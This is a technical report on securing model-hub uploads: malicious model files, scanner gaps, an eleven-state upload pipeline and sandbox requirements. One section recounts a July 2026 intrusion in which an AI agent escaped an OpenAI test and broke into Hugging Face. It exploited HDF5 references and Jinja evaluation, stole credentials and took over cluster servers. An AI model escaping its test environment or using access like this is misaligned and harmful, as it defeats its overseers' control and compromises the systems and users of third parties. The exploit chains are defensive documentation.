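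Keeping a denylist up to date is also harder than JFrog suggests. Ali and Case ran models and watched what they did, and found 41 malicious ones among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026. Picklescan detected 23 of the 41 and ModelScan detected 12. The scanners missed some because their denylists lacked the relevant entries, and others because they couldn't read the file formats.

Allowlists have limits too. *PickleBall* acknowledges that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested new attacks on ten scanners, and the most effective attack had an evasion rate of 63%.

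### Checking how the file uses a name

A list treats every use of `getattr` alike. MalHug, built by Zhao and colleagues, also examines what suspicious code does. It first uses Fickling to turn a suspicious pickle into readable code and extracts any script stored in it. It then traces data through the script from sources, such as an instruction that reads environment variables, to sinks, such as one that sends data over the network. Either instruction can be harmless alone, but a path between them suggests theft. MalHug also uses YARA rules to look for known patterns, such as shell commands that give an attacker remote control.

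The financial technology company Ant Group ran MalHug for three months on its own copy of Hugging Face. Zhao and colleagues report 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle or closely related formats and 15 were Keras models. Some of the 91 were harmless demonstrations by researchers. Zhao's team had no labelled collection to test MalHug on, so MalHug has no published detection rate or false-alarm rate, and the count of 91 doesn't indicate how many malicious models it missed.

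DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, builds on the simulated stack. It lets the model's usual library find the pickle, then diverts it to a simulator before anything executes. The simulator records how the file uses each import that isn't on PyTorch's allowlist. DITTO then uses a language model to classify whether the recorded behavior fits normal loading. In one YOLO model, for instance, `getattr` only fetched the method that runs a detection layer.

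Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. It caught all 92 and raised an average of seven false alarms. A scan took about 4.2 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. Results varied with the language model used. GPT-4.1-nano missed 24 malicious files, mostly harmless demonstrations of an attack, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made no mistakes. An uploader can also put text in a file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues describe only one such test, and although DITTO still recognized the attack, that is too little evidence to rely on. DITTO's judgments seem most useful for sorting the warnings from an allowlist, with a person reviewing the doubtful cases. Because DITTO runs the library's file-reading code, it also needs more isolation than an ordinary static scanner.

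### What to check in other formats

In a Keras model, a scanner has to look for Lambda layers. For older HDF5 files, Zhao and colleagues read the model's description as text and check it layer by layer. They then turn the bytecode stored in any Lambda layer back into readable Python and trace it as they do with pickles. This is practical because Lambda layers are rare. MalHug found 72 in the whole collection, and 15 models used them maliciously, so a Lambda layer is a much stronger warning sign than `getattr`. Newer `.keras` files are ZIP archives. *ModelAudit Scanners*, the documentation for the company Promptfoo's scanner for many model formats, recommends also checking these archives for Python files and executables.

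TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a graph of operations, some of which can read or write files. Ali and Case tried four published attacks that misuse these operations. ModelAudit warned about all four, but gave the same warnings for benign models that used the operations to save and restore weights. As with `getattr`, the operation's name alone isn't enough to identify an attack, so a scanner also has to check which file the operation would open. For example, a model should not open a user's private keys.

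The chat template in a GGUF file needs a separate check. Promptfoo looks for template code that tries to access Python, as in CVE-2024-34359, a flaw that let a malicious template run code through the llama-cpp-python library. That check would miss templates like timdedid's, which don't try to access Python, so the platform should also compare the template with the original model's. Templates also appear in tokenizer configuration files, so the platform should check them even if the weights are in safetensors.

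For Python files, a scanner can parse the source into a tree of statements and list the imports and calls. This is more reliable than searching the text, because a comment that mentions `exec` doesn't produce a call in the tree. Legitimate model code also opens files and downloads data, so the list will still contain many harmless entries. The scanner can narrow it by tracing data from sources to sinks.

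Ordinary antivirus signatures help detect known malware in any kind of file. Scanners can also look for the bytes that mark the start of a program, but short signatures produce false matches in large weights files. Windows programs, for example, begin with the two letters `MZ`. In random data, a given pair of bytes appears about once in every 65,536 positions, so five gigabytes would contain it about 76,000 times by chance. Promptfoo therefore also checks for the small block of code that normally follows `MZ` in a Windows program.

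ModelAudit can examine a model's weights for neurons whose values are unusually large or unusually different from those of other neurons, which may be signs of hidden behavior that someone trained into the model. This check is off by default for large language models, whose weights vary more. An unusual neuron is at most a reason to test how the model behaves.

### How many warnings are false

Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code in model weights is not always malicious. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, Hugging Face marks some harmless models as dangerous and leaves some malicious ones unmarked.

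The available figures suggest that most warnings are false. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their popular repositories that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them all benign. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`. This sample favours false alarms, because people tend to notice and report a widely used malicious model, but Ali and Case found a similar pattern among 10,000 recent uploads. They ran ModelScan, Picklescan, Fickling and ModelAudit on every upload. Of the 565 models that at least one scanner flagged, manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious, so about 98.6% were false alarms.

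At that rate, a platform that received 6,600 models a day would have about 373 to review, of which perhaps five would be malicious. If each review took five minutes, the reviews would take 31 hours a day, enough work for roughly four full-time reviewers. Computing time is a smaller problem. ModelAudit, the slowest of the four scanners in Ali and Case's test, averaged 5.6 seconds per model, so one machine could scan all 6,600 in a little over ten hours.

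JFrog claims that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from other scanners on Hugging Face. If that were true of Ali and Case's sample, about 22 false alarms would remain alongside the eight malicious models, few enough for reviewers to check easily. The figure is JFrog's estimate for its own product, so a platform should test the claim on files it has already reviewed.

### How much scanners disagree

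The 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found show how much a scanner's performance depends on the format:

| Format | Malicious models | ModelScan | Picklescan | Fickling | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pickle | 19 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 16 |
| PyTorch | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Joblib | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Other | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 41 | 12 | 23 | 33 | 38 |

Fickling caught every bare pickle and ModelAudit caught everything in the other formats, so together they would have found all 41. But both also raise many false alarms. Fickling's default list flags nearly everything, and ModelAudit flagged 91 of the 252 benign models in the *PickleBall* collection. ModelAudit's three misses were scans that never finished, so a platform that withholds a file when a scan times out would have stopped those as well.

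Published scores often leave out unfinished scans, which can make a scanner look better than it is. In the test by Lan and colleagues, every verdict ModelScan gave was correct, but those verdicts covered only 22 of the 70 malicious groups of files. Qin and colleagues calculate error rates only for completed scans, so Picklescan's 0% miss rate in their test leaves out seven malicious files it couldn't scan.

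### What a clean result means

A clean result means the scanner found no known pattern in the parts of the file it could read. The set of known patterns depends on the scanner's version and its lists. For example, Picklescan 0.0.31 can find a dangerous import in a file that version 0.0.30 rated only "Suspicious".

A scanner may be able to read only a small part of a repository, or none of it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found in 2025 that none of the scanners on Hugging Face supported the skops format, which the company promotes as secure. It warns that a reassuring label after such a limited check can give users a false sense of security. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 13,466 files that stored objects in unsafe ways. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged 5,137 of them, or 38%. Many of the other 62% were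 in formats that the scanner largely overlooked, so the lack of a warning did little to show whether they were malicious.

Platforms could make their labels more informative by listing what each scanner checked. For example, they could replace "No issues found" with "Picklescan 1.0.4 read one pickle and found no listed imports. No scanner checked the chat template or the two Python files."

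## The order of steps from upload to release

A scan protects people only if it finishes before users or the platform's own worker processes open the file. The platform therefore needs a fixed order of steps and a way to stop files from skipping one. A state machine provides both by listing the states an upload can be in and the moves allowed between them. A database records each upload's state, and every worker process checks that record before touching the file, so the preview service can't open a file whose scan is unfinished.

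### Eleven states

An upload begins in quarantine, storage that holds it as plain bytes and that no other service may open or serve. It then moves through these states:

| State | Input | Output | Permitted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive | Bytes from the uploader | One file in quarantine | Broken connection or hard size cap reached: delete the partial file |
| 2. Compute digest | The quarantined file | A digest, under which the platform stores the file | Digest differs from the one the uploader's software sent: request a new upload |
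| 3. Apply size limits | The file's final length | A list of scanners that can handle a file this large | Over the account's limit: reject. Too large for a required scanner: hold |
| 4. Identify | Bytes from the start and end | Every format in which a loader might accept the file | No known format: hold |
| 5. Validate structure | The file and the list of formats | A map of members or tensors that accounts for every byte | Damage, gaps or two possible readings: reject or hold |
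| 6. Scan | Members, read in small blocks | A result from each scanner and a digest of each member | Error or timeout: retry, then hold |
| 7. Decide | All results so far | Permission to continue | Dangerous content: reject. Missing result: hold |
| 8. Extract | The approved archive and an empty folder | Separate files | Limit reached or member refused: delete the folder and hold |
| 9. Scan again | The extracted files | New results and a comparison with state 6 | Any finding or difference: hold |
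| 10. Convert or load | Approved files, inside a sandbox | New files, such as safetensors weights | Crash or forbidden access: discard the worker and hold |
| 11. Release | The digests of all files in this version | A public version made up of exactly those files | Any mismatch: hold |

A file that fails any step does not move to the next one. If the platform rejects the file, it tells the uploader why. If the platform holds the file, it keeps it in quarantine until a retry produces a clear result or a reviewer makes a decision.

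The platform has to enforce the hard size cap during the upload, because an endless upload would otherwise fill the quarantine before state 3. The limits in state 3 depend on the file's final length, and they matter because some scanners can't read very large files. In the forum thread *ClamAV*, a Hugging Face user reported that this free antivirus program couldn't scan files over 2 GB and asked how the company handled larger ones. A platform with such a scanner has to record a 5 GB file as unscanned and decide in advance which other checks are enough for that format.

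Many uploads need only eight of the states. A safetensors file has nothing to extract or convert, so it can go from state 7 to state 11. The record should show "not needed" for the states in between, because blank entries would make an unnecessary scan look the same as a skipped one.

Besides finding malware, state 9 lets the platform check that two of its own programs read the archive the same way. The platform has now read it once as a stream and once by extracting it, so it can compare the names, sizes and digests of the members from each reading. *tar-codec* (Woodruff, 2026) describes TAR files that could look safe to a package index but produce an extra file when an installer unpacked them. Python developers mostly treat this as a minor problem, because the packages that use TAR are allowed to run code during installation anyway. It is more serious for an archive of model weights, which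 is not allowed to run code.

### What an attacker gains from a different order

| Mistake | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Extracting before scanning | The archive can write outside its folder or fill the disk before any scanner has read it |
| Loading the model to read its metadata | Code in the upload runs on the worker and can take any keys stored there |
| Choosing a scanner by the file's extension | Renaming the file changes which scanner examines it, or avoids them all |
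| Serving the file during the scan | Everyone who downloads it in that time keeps a copy, whatever the scan finds |
| Letting the file change after the check | A harmless file gets the approval and users receive a harmful one |

Loading a model to read its metadata is probably the most tempting of these mistakes, because platform operators want to complete a new model's page as soon as possible. The header already parsed in state 5 is usually enough to get a parameter count. Other features run a general-purpose tool on the upload, and the tool may do more than the platform's programmers realize.

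One example is the May 2026 attack on rubydoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for new packages in the Ruby programming language. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, explains that a settings file in a package could make the documentation tool load a script from the same package. Publishing a package was enough to run code on the site's builder, even if nobody installed it. The builder had network access and stored keys for publishing packages, which the attackers took and used to publish more packages. Better isolation would have limited the damage, but the builder also opened the packages before anything had checked their settings.

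Serving a file before its scan finishes can expose many users to a harmful model, even if the scan is quick. A repository with a million downloads a month averages about 23 a minute. If someone takes over the account that owns it and uploads a harmful version, a five-minute scan leaves time for about 115 downloads. The platform can't delete those copies when it later removes the file.

APT, the program that installs software on Debian Linux, had a flaw that could make it install different bytes from the ones it had verified. It could merge two package downloads if a redirect gave them the same address. Nesbitt reports that, after a retry, an attacker on the network could replace a package that APT had already verified and run code with full administrator rights. A platform has the same problem if a worker scans a file at one location and the release service later copies whatever is there.

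### When a check gives no result

A permissive platform releases a file unless a scanner reports a threat, while a strict platform releases it only if every required check has passed. Their decisions differ only when a scan crashes, times out or never starts. In those cases, the permissive platform releases the file and the strict one holds it. The strict policy is called failing closed.

The difference matters because an attacker can often cause the error. The nullifAI models contained broken pickles, which made Picklescan stop before it looked for dangerous functions. On a permissive platform, an attacker can get a malicious model released by crashing the scanner, which is usually easier than fooling it.

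Most errors probably have innocent causes, such as a worker restarting or running out of memory, so the platform should retry the scan before involving a reviewer. Suppose 2% of scans fail because of the machine, independently of the file. The chance of three such failures in a row is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, which at 6,600 uploads a day is about one file every 19 days. When a file fails on three different machines, the cause is almost certainly in the file, and a reviewer should look at it.

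When a platform fails closed, a broken scanner delays every upload that requires it. An attacker could delay other people's uploads by sending thousands of files that crash the scanner. Limits on each account and a separate queue for files that fail repeatedly help with this. The platform should also require only checks that suit the file's format. A pickle scanner has nothing to examine in a valid safetensors file, so an outage of that scanner shouldn't delay the file.

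### Binding the verdict to a digest

A scan result applies to the exact bytes scanned, so the platform should attach it to the file's digest, not to its name, repository or uploader. A useful record contains the digest, the versions of the scanner and its rules, the time of the scan, the parts of the file the scanner read and the result. The digest must come from a hash function such as SHA-256. With MD5 or SHA-1, an attacker can construct two different files with the same digest, get the harmless one approved and then substitute the other.

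The simplest way to prevent a later change is to store each file under its digest and never overwrite it. A changed file then has a different digest, so it is stored separately and has no approval. To release a file, the platform adds a public link to the stored copy. If it has to copy the file elsewhere, it should compute the digest again. According to Nesbitt, the installer mise recomputes the digests of files in its download cache before each reuse.

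A loader usually needs several files from a repository, and files that were safe together yesterday may not be safe with today's configuration. The platform should therefore approve each version as a whole, using a list of its file paths and digests. If a new version changes only the chat template, the platform can reuse the scan results for the weights, but it has to scan the template and decide again whether to approve the version. The list can't cover code outside the repository, so the platform should treat any reference to such code as a finding. In CVE-2026-4372, for example, the configuration pointed to Python files in a second repository.

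The information on the model's page should come from the approved files too. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI never compares a package's own list of the other packages it needs with the list in PyPI's JSON interface. A security scanner that relies on the interface could therefore miss a dependency that an installer would fetch. PyPI has postponed the fix because it would have to rewrite its upload process and then reprocess its archive. A model platform can avoid that work by reading the displayed details from the file in state 5.

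### One checkpoint from start to finish

Suppose a small company uploads `pytorch_model.bin`, a 2.6 GB file that holds 1.3 billion two-byte numbers. It also uploads a configuration file and tokenizer files, which go through the same states separately.

1. **Receive.** The platform writes the bytes to quarantine and counts them as they arrive. The model's page shows "processing" to the company and doesn't exist for anyone else.
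2. **Compute digest.** The platform calculates the digest while receiving the file. It matches the one from the company's upload program, so nothing changed on the way.
3. **Apply size limits.** The file is under the account's limit. It exceeds the 2 GB limit of the antivirus program, so the platform notes that this scanner can work only on the individual members.
4. **Identify.** The file begins and ends like a ZIP, and its members are those of a PyTorch checkpoint. The extension `.bin` is normal for this format.
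5. **Validate structure.** The directory lists 404 members: 400 blocks of numbers, one pickle and three small records. The local headers agree with it, and no bytes are left over.
6. **Scan.** A reader goes through the members in blocks of 1 MB. One pickle scanner finds only three imported names, all on the allowlist. The other stops with an error because the checksum of block 217 is wrong. Two retries on other machines end at the same block.
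7. **Decide.** The platform has one pass and one error, so it holds the file. It tells the company which block is damaged and suggests saving the model again.

The company finds that a failing disk corrupted its copy. It exports the model again and uploads the new file, which starts at state 1 with no results because its digest is different. This file passes the first seven states.

8. **Extract.** The antivirus program needs separate files, so a worker unpacks the archive into an empty folder with a limit of 3 GB. It writes 404 files, with a total of 2.6 GB.
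9. **Scan again.** The antivirus program finds nothing. The digests of all 404 files match those from state 6.
10. **Convert or load.** A sandboxed worker loads the checkpoint with PyTorch's restricted unpickler and writes a safetensors copy. That copy is a new file. It gets its own digest and goes through the states from 2 onwards, without another extraction or conversion.
11. **Release.** The platform publishes a version that lists the digests of the original checkpoint, the safetensors copy, the configuration and the tokenizer files. It then deletes the extracted files.

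At a reading speed of 500 MB a second, each pass over the file takes about five seconds. The second upload needs perhaps six passes, including the checks on the converted copy, so reading takes about half a minute. The company waits much longer for its own upload to finish and for workers to become free.

### Scanning stored files again

A scan result can go out of date even if the file hasn't changed. For example, Picklescan 0.0.31 fixed three flaws that had let dangerous pickles past earlier versions. A platform that recorded the scanner version with each result could immediately list every file last scanned with an older version. Without those records, it would have to rescan every file or guess which ones need it.

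The time a rescan takes depends on how much of each file must be read to apply the new rule. The GGUF files on the Hub hold 2.56 million gigabytes of weights. At 500 MB a second, one machine would take 59 days to read them, and a hundred machines would take about 14 hours. But a new rule for chat templates requires only the headers. If each of the 226,310 repositories had ten files with 10 MB headers, one machine could read all the headers in under 13 hours. The platform could also save the headers, pickles, templates and Python files from its original scan, since nearly all new rules concern these parts. A new antivirus signature may still require the full files.

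Platforms should rescan the most popular models first. About 49,000 repositories, 1.5% of the total, account for nearly all downloads. At ModelAudit's average of 5.6 seconds per model, ten machines could rescan them in less than eight hours. Recent uploads should probably come next, since fewer people have had time to examine them.

When a scanner improves, the platform can reasonably require the current version for new uploads and leave older files available until they are rescanned, since withdrawing every file each time would be impractical. If the rescan flags a file, the platform blocks that file's digest everywhere, including in older versions of the repository and in copies under other accounts. It should also notify people who downloaded the file, where it knows who they are.

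### What model hubs do now

Siddiq and colleagues compared the official documentation of five hubs in January 2026. Siddiq and colleagues found automated malware scanning on only one of them:

| Hub | Check on upload | Documented malware scanning | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Automated scans | Yes, with several scanners | Badges on files and banners on pages |
| ModelScope | None documented | None | About custom code, after download |
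| OpenCSG | None documented | None | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review each change | None | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | No automated check | None | A prompt before custom code runs |

A hub may scan files without documenting the scans. OpenMMLab comes closest to reviewing everything before release, but it is a tiny hub. Hugging Face's verified-organization badges confirm who owns an account but don't mean that anyone has audited its models.

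Hugging Face scans every file for malware, with a scan triggered by each commit (a saved change to a repository), according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Cisco provides the scanning platform and an updated version of the scanner, ClamAV. According to Siddiq and colleagues, each push also triggers Picklescan, which scans pickles, and TruffleHog, which looks for passwords and keys left in files. Protect AI and JFrog also scan model files, and Hugging Face displays their results. Since October 2025, file pages have also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), so users can see them before downloading.

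Hugging Face uses scan results as labels. If a scan marks a file as unsafe, the site warns visitors and the company advises the owner to remove the file. *Malware Scanning* doesn't describe any automatic block, and it links to an example of an infected file in a public repository named 42-eicar-street, so a flagged file can stay online. Staff do disable repositories, as they did with ARTEX's within a day, but that happens after release.

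The scan also takes place after the file has appeared on the site, so in terms of the eleven states, release comes before the scan. Hugging Face says that scanning can take a few minutes, and that when a file has no badge, its scan may be waiting to start, may be running or may have failed. A visitor therefore can't tell a file that is still being scanned from one that crashed the scanner. For the false Qwen2 model, some scanners still had no result after three days.

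Hugging Face says that a repository will appear safe again once the owner removes the suspicious file. But deleting a file from the newest version normally leaves it in the repository's older versions. Blocking the file by its digest would cover those versions too.

It is less clear when models are rescanned. In March 2025, Hugging Face also ran a scan whenever someone visited a repository page, which would have updated the results for popular models. The July 2026 version of its page on scanning mentions only commits as a trigger. JFrog scans public models every few hours, so at least one outside scanner seems to recheck them regularly.

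Other tools can still use a platform's labels to block models. Cloudsmith sells a proxy that sits between a customer's developers and Hugging Face and can refuse models based on Hugging Face's scan results. Someone who loads a model by name from a script without such a proxy doesn't get this protection, and doesn't see the badge because they never visit the model's page.

Removing a file from one hub also doesn't remove it from the others, so a malicious GGUF file stayed in Ollama's library after Hugging Face had disabled it. Hubs could exchange the digests of files they have blocked, which would take little effort and wouldn't require sharing the files themselves.

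### How PyPI refuses uploads

PyPI is a useful comparison because it rejects some files before anyone can install them. Its current upload interface keeps the uploader's connection open while it processes the file, according to *PEP 694*, which proposes a replacement. So the uploader learns immediately whether PyPI has accepted the file. This would work poorly for a 100 GB model because the uploader might have to start again after a network failure.

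The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes a proposal for upload sessions. An uploader would open a session, add files, preview the result at a private address and then publish everything at once. Model platforms could scan the files during the preview, when the uploader can test the page but the public can't download anything.

In 2026 PyPI added to the ZIP rules it had introduced the year before. It reports adding checks on source packages and ready-built ones over several months, with more to follow, so that programs are less likely to interpret the same file differently. According to its *Archive Formats*, PyPI rejects files with negative offsets, duplicate extra metadata or invalid file names, and ZIPs with comments or other data at the end. TAR files must use the pax variant and can't contain sparse members, which leave out long runs of zeros.

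The Python packaging standard PEP 625 already required source packages to use the pax format. *What would it look like to have a new archival format*, a discussion among packaging developers, reports that a significant percentage of packages broke this rule, including some made after it took effect. Enforcing the rule requires a check at upload.

Since July 2026, PyPI has also refused new files for releases more than 14 days old. This prevents someone who steals a project's publishing key from adding a harmful file to an old release that many people trust. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known attack of this kind and says this is because attackers had not noticed the possibility. The maintainers had discussed the limit since 2024 and returned to it after attackers compromised two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, in March 2026. Mike Fiedler of PyPI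 has proposed reducing the limit to seven days.

A model hub couldn't simply copy this rule, because owners often correct a configuration or template months later. It can instead treat each change as a new upload and send it through all the states, while users who asked for a particular version keep getting the old files. In the Mir2k case, the harmful templates arrived two and four days after the models, so a 14-day limit would have allowed them.

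### Delay, cost and honest uploaders

Holding uploads for checks delays honest users. A short delay matters little for most models, since few people ever download them. It matters more to a company with a scheduled launch. With a staged release, the company can upload the model the day before, let the checks finish and publish on time.

A longer delay may be worthwhile for recommendations and automatic updates. Dominic Tassio and colleagues studied 520 malicious versions of packages on npm, the main repository for JavaScript. Nesbitt reports that 69% of the attack windows closed within eight days. Weighted by downloads, the figure was 94.2%, so people evidently found the popular malicious versions sooner. The study covers only malware that somebody eventually found, and waiting helps only if someone examines the files during the delay. Even so, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates,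 now waits three days by default, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026).

A model platform could release a checked file to anyone who requests it by name but keep it out of search results and trending lists for a few days. Even a one-day wait for new accounts would have kept Open-OSS/privacy-filter from topping the trending list within hours and given researchers time to examine the repository.

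Scanning uploads repeatedly takes less computing than the size of the Hub suggests. GGUF repositories average about 11 GB. If all 6,600 new repositories a day were that large, the platform would receive about 75 TB a day. One machine reading 500 MB a second can read 43 TB a day, so five passes would take about nine machines. A slow antivirus program running at 50 MB a second would need about 17 machines for its pass alone. A company that stores petabytes of models can afford this, but it may have more trouble finding reviewers. PyPI, one of the busiest services in software, has only one person on its safety team, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

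False alarms are the strongest reason not to block every upload a scanner flags. At the rate Ali and Case found, blocking on any warning would hold nearly 370 harmless uploads a day. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says pickle isn't going away soon, so a ban on the format would exclude many useful models. The platform can release data-only files and allowlisted pickles automatically and send the rest to reviewers. It should require agreement between scanners only where their past results justify it.

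Uploaders also need to know how to fix a rejected file. When a programmer named konstin proposed a new check for PyPI in February 2026, a reviewer asked whether affected people could fix the problem with their usual tools. konstin replied that users of one build tool could upgrade it, but for the others it wasn't clear whether the tools were faulty or people were renaming files by hand. PyPI handled another rule, a 128-character limit on version numbers, more easily by measuring its effect beforehand. Only two of about 9.9 million releases exceeded the limit, and both could stay.

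Security researchers sometimes upload dangerous files on purpose, to test scanners or document an attack. Hugging Face's content policy, in a copy published by ConductAtlas, prohibits content that attempts to transmit malicious code. Enforced literally, this rule could exclude samples that help people build better scanners. A platform can make a labelled exception for a particular digest, with an expiry date and a named reviewer. The file keeps its "dangerous" result, stays out of search, and requires a separate confirmation before download. Loading libraries should refuse it by default, because researchers don't need `from_pretrained` to study its bytes.

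## Isolating conversion and loading

A platform can identify and scan most uploads without executing anything in them, but it usually has to load a file to convert a pickle checkpoint, generate a sample picture for a preview or run hosted inference. It may also load a suspicious file to observe its behavior, since some malicious code is easier to recognize when it runs than by inspecting the file.

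Conversion and loading come after the scans, but a clean scan doesn't make them safe. Picklescan missed 18 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found. Scanners also can't warn about a loader flaw that nobody has discovered yet. And a warning helps only if the platform acts on it. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz found that Hugging Face would still run pickle models that its scanner had marked as dangerous, because so many people used the format.

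A platform should therefore expect that some upload will eventually compromise the worker that loads it. The damage then depends on what that worker can access, and in July 2026 one of Hugging Face's workers had broad access.

### How the July 2026 intrusion began

An AI agent that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke in through the software that processes datasets for the Hub. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), a malicious dataset used two code paths in that software to run code on a processing worker. The company's longer account of 27 July changed one detail. The security company Elastic explains that both flaws were in the same loader, which followed the dataset's configuration, but the first only disclosed files and the second let the dataset run code.

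The first flaw involved HDF5, the format of older Keras models. An HDF5 file can keep its numbers in a separate file and store only the path to it. Heber (2026), who directs The HDF Group, the organization behind the format, writes that the agent uploaded valid HDF5 files whose paths pointed to files on Hugging Face's server. The dataset service read those files and returned their contents, including the worker's environment variables, through its API. Hugging Face's allowlist of web addresses that the loader could contact had blocked the agent's earlier attempts to reach internal cloud addresses, but it didn't cover paths on the local disk.

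The second flaw was that the loader evaluated part of the dataset's configuration as Jinja, the language used for chat templates. The agent used this to run Python on the worker.

Displaying a dataset requires very little access, but this worker had much more:

- Its environment variables contained secrets and access tokens, and the agent could also read the worker's source code, according to the Hugging Face summary quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.
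- It could contact the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which a server gets temporary credentials. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) describes how the agent used them to identify itself to the Kubernetes cluster as the server.
- With that identity, it could request tokens belonging to other services. One of these, a storage driver, had permission to create containers anywhere in the cluster.

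The agent used that permission to take full control of the server. It then read the cluster's stored secrets, which included a credential with administrator rights on two clusters, and found in an environment variable a database password with no expiry date. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reports that the agent went from control of the server to a working database login in six minutes.

Hugging Face closed both paths in the loader, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the credentials. It also set stricter rules for which containers its clusters accept, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company blocked containers from reaching the metadata service only after the incident. Hugging Face made the HDF5 repair in its own software, and Heber notes that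 the HDF5 library had behaved as documented and did not change.

Removing the worker's access probably matters more than closing the two paths. The agent found two flaws in one loader, so there may well be others. After exploiting the second flaw, as trackr.live points out, the agent rarely needed another software vulnerability because it could use existing credentials and permissions. If the worker had held no credentials or permissions, the first flaw would have disclosed little of value, and the second would have given the agent a machine it couldn't leave without breaking out of the sandbox.

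The agent got in through a dataset and never needed a model, but model loaders have had the same kind of flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-1669 Detail* describes how a `.keras` model could make Keras read local files through HDF5's external references. The first fix missed virtual datasets, another HDF5 feature that takes data from other files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, listed the remaining flaw on 1 July, eight days before the agent's campaign began. Rapid7 gives Keras 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 as the versions with the full fix.

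Heber recommends that services refuse external storage in untrusted HDF5 files unless they need it, and treat external links, virtual datasets and plugins with the same caution. An inspection tool should list these references without following them. This is sound advice for models too, since there is rarely a good reason for a model's weights to be in a file elsewhere on the platform's disk.

### Two warnings from 2024

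Hugging Face had received similar warnings about its model services, including the one that converted PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the safetensors library, listed code execution in the conversion tool among its findings. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that the public service that used the tool could be hijacked.

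Anyone could enter the name of any public repository, and the service would load its checkpoint with an unrestricted `torch.load`. It then offered the converted file to the repository's owner in a pull request from an official account called SFconvertbot.

HiddenLayer submitted an altered model, and code in the model ran inside the service. The code that created the pull requests ran in the same container and read the bot's access token from an environment variable. HiddenLayer did not take the token, but the container could connect to outside websites, so an attacker could have sent the token to one and used it to propose changes to any repository under the bot's name. Repository owners had good reason to trust that name because the bot had made 42,657 contributions, some of which Google and Microsoft had accepted.

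The service compared the sizes of the original and converted files and stopped if they differed by more than 1%. But this check ran in the same Python process as HiddenLayer's code, which replaced it with a function that checked nothing. In a separate copy of the setup, HiddenLayer found that changes made by one job were still there after the page reloaded. On the live service, an attacker might therefore have been able to alter every model that other people converted afterwards. HiddenLayer notified Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could shut down or protect the service, but doesn't mention a repair in its account.

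The other warning, in April 2024, concerned shared inference. Wiz uploaded a private copy of the language model GPT-2 that ran code when loaded, then opened it through Hugging Face's hosted inference service. From the model's container, Wiz could reach the metadata service, take on the server's identity and read secrets in the cluster. An attacker could have used those secrets to reach other customers' models. Wiz recommended a setting that stops containers from using the metadata service. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the repairs and announced at the time that it had begun using Wiz's tools to look for vulnerabilities and unsafe cloud settings.

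Two years later, the OpenAI agent got the server's identity from a dataset worker in the same way. Presumably the earlier repair covered the inference service but not every cluster. Wiz had similarly found that in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for small applications, running applications were well isolated but the build step could overwrite other customers' software images in a shared internal store. A platform needs to apply the same rules to every worker that opens uploads, including those not thought of as running models.

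Replicate, a company that runs customers' models in the cloud, kept each model in a container and gave the sensitive work to a trusted program next to it, called the director. The two shared a network, according to *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, so a hostile model could have listened to the director's unencrypted traffic, which included secret tokens. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* concludes that an attacker could have reached the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. On 2 February, less than a day after consulting Wiz, Replicate removed the network privileges that made listening possible, and since 20 February it has encrypted all internal traffic from model containers. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

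Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, later described a similar case on Google's Vertex AI platform, where a deployed malicious model could copy all the other fine-tuned models in the same project.

### Requirements for the sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. Nearly every requirement in this table corresponds to something that was missing in one of these cases:

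| Requirement | In practice | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| One upload per environment | Start a fresh environment for each job and destroy it afterwards | One upload alters the results of later jobs, as in HiddenLayer's test |
| No credentials | No secrets in files or environment variables, no cluster identity, no metadata service | The intruder moves on to other systems, as in July 2026 |
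| No outbound network | Block every connection, including name lookups | Code sends out stolen data or fetches more code |
| Read-only input | Provide only the files for this job, and prevent changes to them | The loader returns the platform's own files, or a job alters the approved upload |
| Resource limits | Cap memory, disk space, processes and time | One upload stops other jobs on the machine |
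| Strong boundary | Separate kernel, ordinary user account, no access to the host's container controls | Code leaves the sandbox and reaches other customers |
| Untrusted output | Collect the results from outside and check them as a new upload | Hostile code approves its own output, as with the size check |

A worker without credentials or network access can't download its own input, so a trusted program outside the sandbox has to fetch it. It finds the approved file by its digest, makes the file available inside the sandbox and starts the job. When the job ends, the program collects the result from an output folder. Replicate's director had a similar role, and its flaw shows that the trusted program must not share a network with the code it supervises.

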